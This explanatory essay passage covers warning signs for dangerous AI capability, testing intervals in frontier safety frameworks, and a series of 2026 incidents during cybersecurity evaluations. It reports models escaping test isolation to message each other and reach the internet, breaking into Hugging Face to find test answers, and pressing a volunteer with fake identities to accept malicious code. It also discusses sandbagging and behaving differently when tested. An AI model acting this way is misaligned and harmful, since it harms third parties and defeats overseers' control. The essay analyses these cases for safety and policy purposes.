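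Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the new statement shifts the burden of proof, tipping the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, criticizes the statement for leaving the expected pace unclear. The pace matters because a continuous series of systems could take two years or twenty. In the statement, OpenAI expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years.

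OpenAI still held this position in July 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. The company presents this as a success for releasing models in stages, and for this model it seems to have been one.

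### How often developers test

A testing interval can use up much of the warning time. If a sign appears the day after a test, nobody sees it until the next one. If tests are six months apart and the sign appears when capability is at one eighth of the dangerous level, a capability that doubles every four months would reach about a third of that level by the next test. One that doubles every two months would reach the dangerous level by then.

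Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, committed the company to testing its most powerful models "regularly". It set an alert threshold for each early-warning test, to flag models that might soon reach a critical capability level. Google DeepMind (2025) has since replaced that version but kept the early-warning tests in version 3.0. In April 2026, version 3.1 added a new kind of capability level for the company to track in some areas. It was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in July 2026.

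GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover released models and internal models that Anthropic judges could add significant risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still requires these reports. The February and August reports came about six months apart, and a capability that doubles every four months would grow nearly threefold in that time. Anthropic also tests models before releasing them, so the reporting interval mainly determines how often outsiders get a full account.

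Testing at fixed time intervals protects less as progress speeds up. Developers could instead test after a set increase in computing power or research effort, which fits Google DeepMind's assumption better. They would then need enough staff and automation to finish each round of tests before the next was due.

### How warning fails while progress is smooth

A dangerous use can have its own threshold, separate from any payoff threshold. Shah and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the worst harms depend on complex plans, which need reliable performance. But an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need reliability. A customer would consider a model useless at a task it completes once in a hundred attempts, yet an attacker with that success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. So a model can become dangerous well before its average score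 looks impressive.

A model whose training has made it favour some outcome may also have a reason to score low on tests, if a high score would lead developers to restrict or retrain it. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. If a test reveals only a quarter of a model's real capability, the warning loses two doublings, or 8 of the 12 months in the first example. The same loss can occur when testers simply don't know the best way to use a model. Shah and colleagues worry that outsiders might discover a better technique after release and suddenly give many users abilities that nobody had tested.

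Early signs can also give false reassurance. A company might argue that progress is smooth, that its last model caused no disaster and that the next one is only slightly better. That argument is reasonable for a single release, but the risk adds up over many. If each of 20 releases carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 18%.

A quiet period is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If such a flaw would come to light within a month 90% of the time, a quiet month lowers the chance that the model is flawed to about 2%. If it would come to light only 10% of the time, a quiet month lowers that chance only to about 18%.

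In a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a test in January. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the break-in involved an unreleased version running without the usual safeguards, but the model's record was less clean than it had seemed.

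### The test incidents of 2026

The January break-in was one of several in 2026 in which models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Developers run these tests to measure how dangerous a model could be. They ask it to break into a simulated network, usually after switching off the safeguards that customers' versions have.

The best-known case began at OpenAI, where models in separate tests found a way to message one another and reach the internet, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message dates from 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not learn what it meant. On 11 July the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to their test.

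Hugging Face shut the intruder out two days later and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company linked it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic responded by searching its own records, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search began on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic told the testing company and started contacting the victims on 27 July. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, because the first search had missed a set of records.

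On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected unusual traffic leaving one of its tests. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

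| Incident | Earliest known activity | Who recognised it, and when | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 12 May | OpenAI's security staff, 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April | Anthropic's own search, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic's wider search, August | September |
| AISI | 25 July | AISI's general security monitoring, 28 July | 4 August |

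Most of the delay came before the organisations understood what had happened. Once they did, most disclosed it within about a week. About six weeks passed between the first sighting at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face. A capability that doubles every four months would have grown by only about 30% in that time, so rapid progress does not explain the missed warning. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, long enough for the same capability to more than triple.

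Tracking revenue would have given no warning of the Hugging Face break-in, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. Both companies had focused much of their monitoring on products and employees' everyday use of AI, and watched the tests less closely. OpenAI calculates that its existing monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

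Smooth progress can make an old decision unsafe. AISI deliberately gave models internet access because it considered the risk acceptable for earlier generations. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The first explanation of an incident can also be too mild. In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they treated real targets as part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation after experiments in which it changed the evidence the models saw. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Its audits before release had given no warning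 of problems this severe.

The incidents are stronger evidence that such behaviour is possible than of how common it is, because the conditions were unusual and the cases were not independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by one company, Irregular. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about another case caused by a faulty setup. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, and concludes that the shared supplier was a large part of the problem.

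### What changed afterwards

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule shortens the time needed to agree on a response.

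Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that can block a model's action before it takes effect. Anthropic also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, state what is off limits and check that each task has a solution. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring.

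In a simulated repeat of the worst Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the situation was simulated, so the results may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

These incidents worked as warnings in that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases within two days, and the organisations changed their practices within weeks. They could do this because the models did limited harm. Nobody knows whether the behaviour appeared at an eighth of a dangerous level or at half.

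### Which safety work can wait for a sign

Safety work can wait for a warning sign if people can finish it within the warning time and a first failure would be survivable. Developers can often fix a known fault in a few weeks or months. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their goals by early summer. Projects of this length fit within a 12-month warning, but could easily overrun a 6-month one if people were slow to notice the sign.

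| Area | Can improve with each model | Must be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | New tests based on observed failures | Access to unreleased models and staff to test them |
| Monitoring | Fewer false alarms | Power to stop a model at once |
| Containment | Repairs to weaknesses that models find | Isolation from the internet and other systems |
| Training | Removal of tasks that reward cheating | A way to supervise models more capable than people |
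| Cooperation | Shared incident reports | Agreed rules for slowing down, with a way to check them |

Gradual progress helps most with the middle column. When a weak model cheats on a test, its developers learn which tasks reward cheating and can correct those tasks before training a stronger model. These lessons are less useful if the stronger model fails in a new way. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models and had tried to reduce them, but it had never tested a model in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

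Developers may use AI to do safety work faster, which Shah and colleagues consider necessary if AI also speeds up capability progress. But some safety work depends on people, which limits the gain just as waiting for experiments does in AI research. If AI does half of a 12-month project ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.6 months, slightly longer than a 6-month warning allows. Starting the human half early would help more than speeding up the AI half further.

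Agreements between rivals are a clear example of work that must start early. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace "as soon as possible". Companies would have to agree on what counts as a warning sign, who checks for it and how everyone responds. If they started only after the sign appeared, they would be negotiating when the leading developer had the most to lose by stopping.
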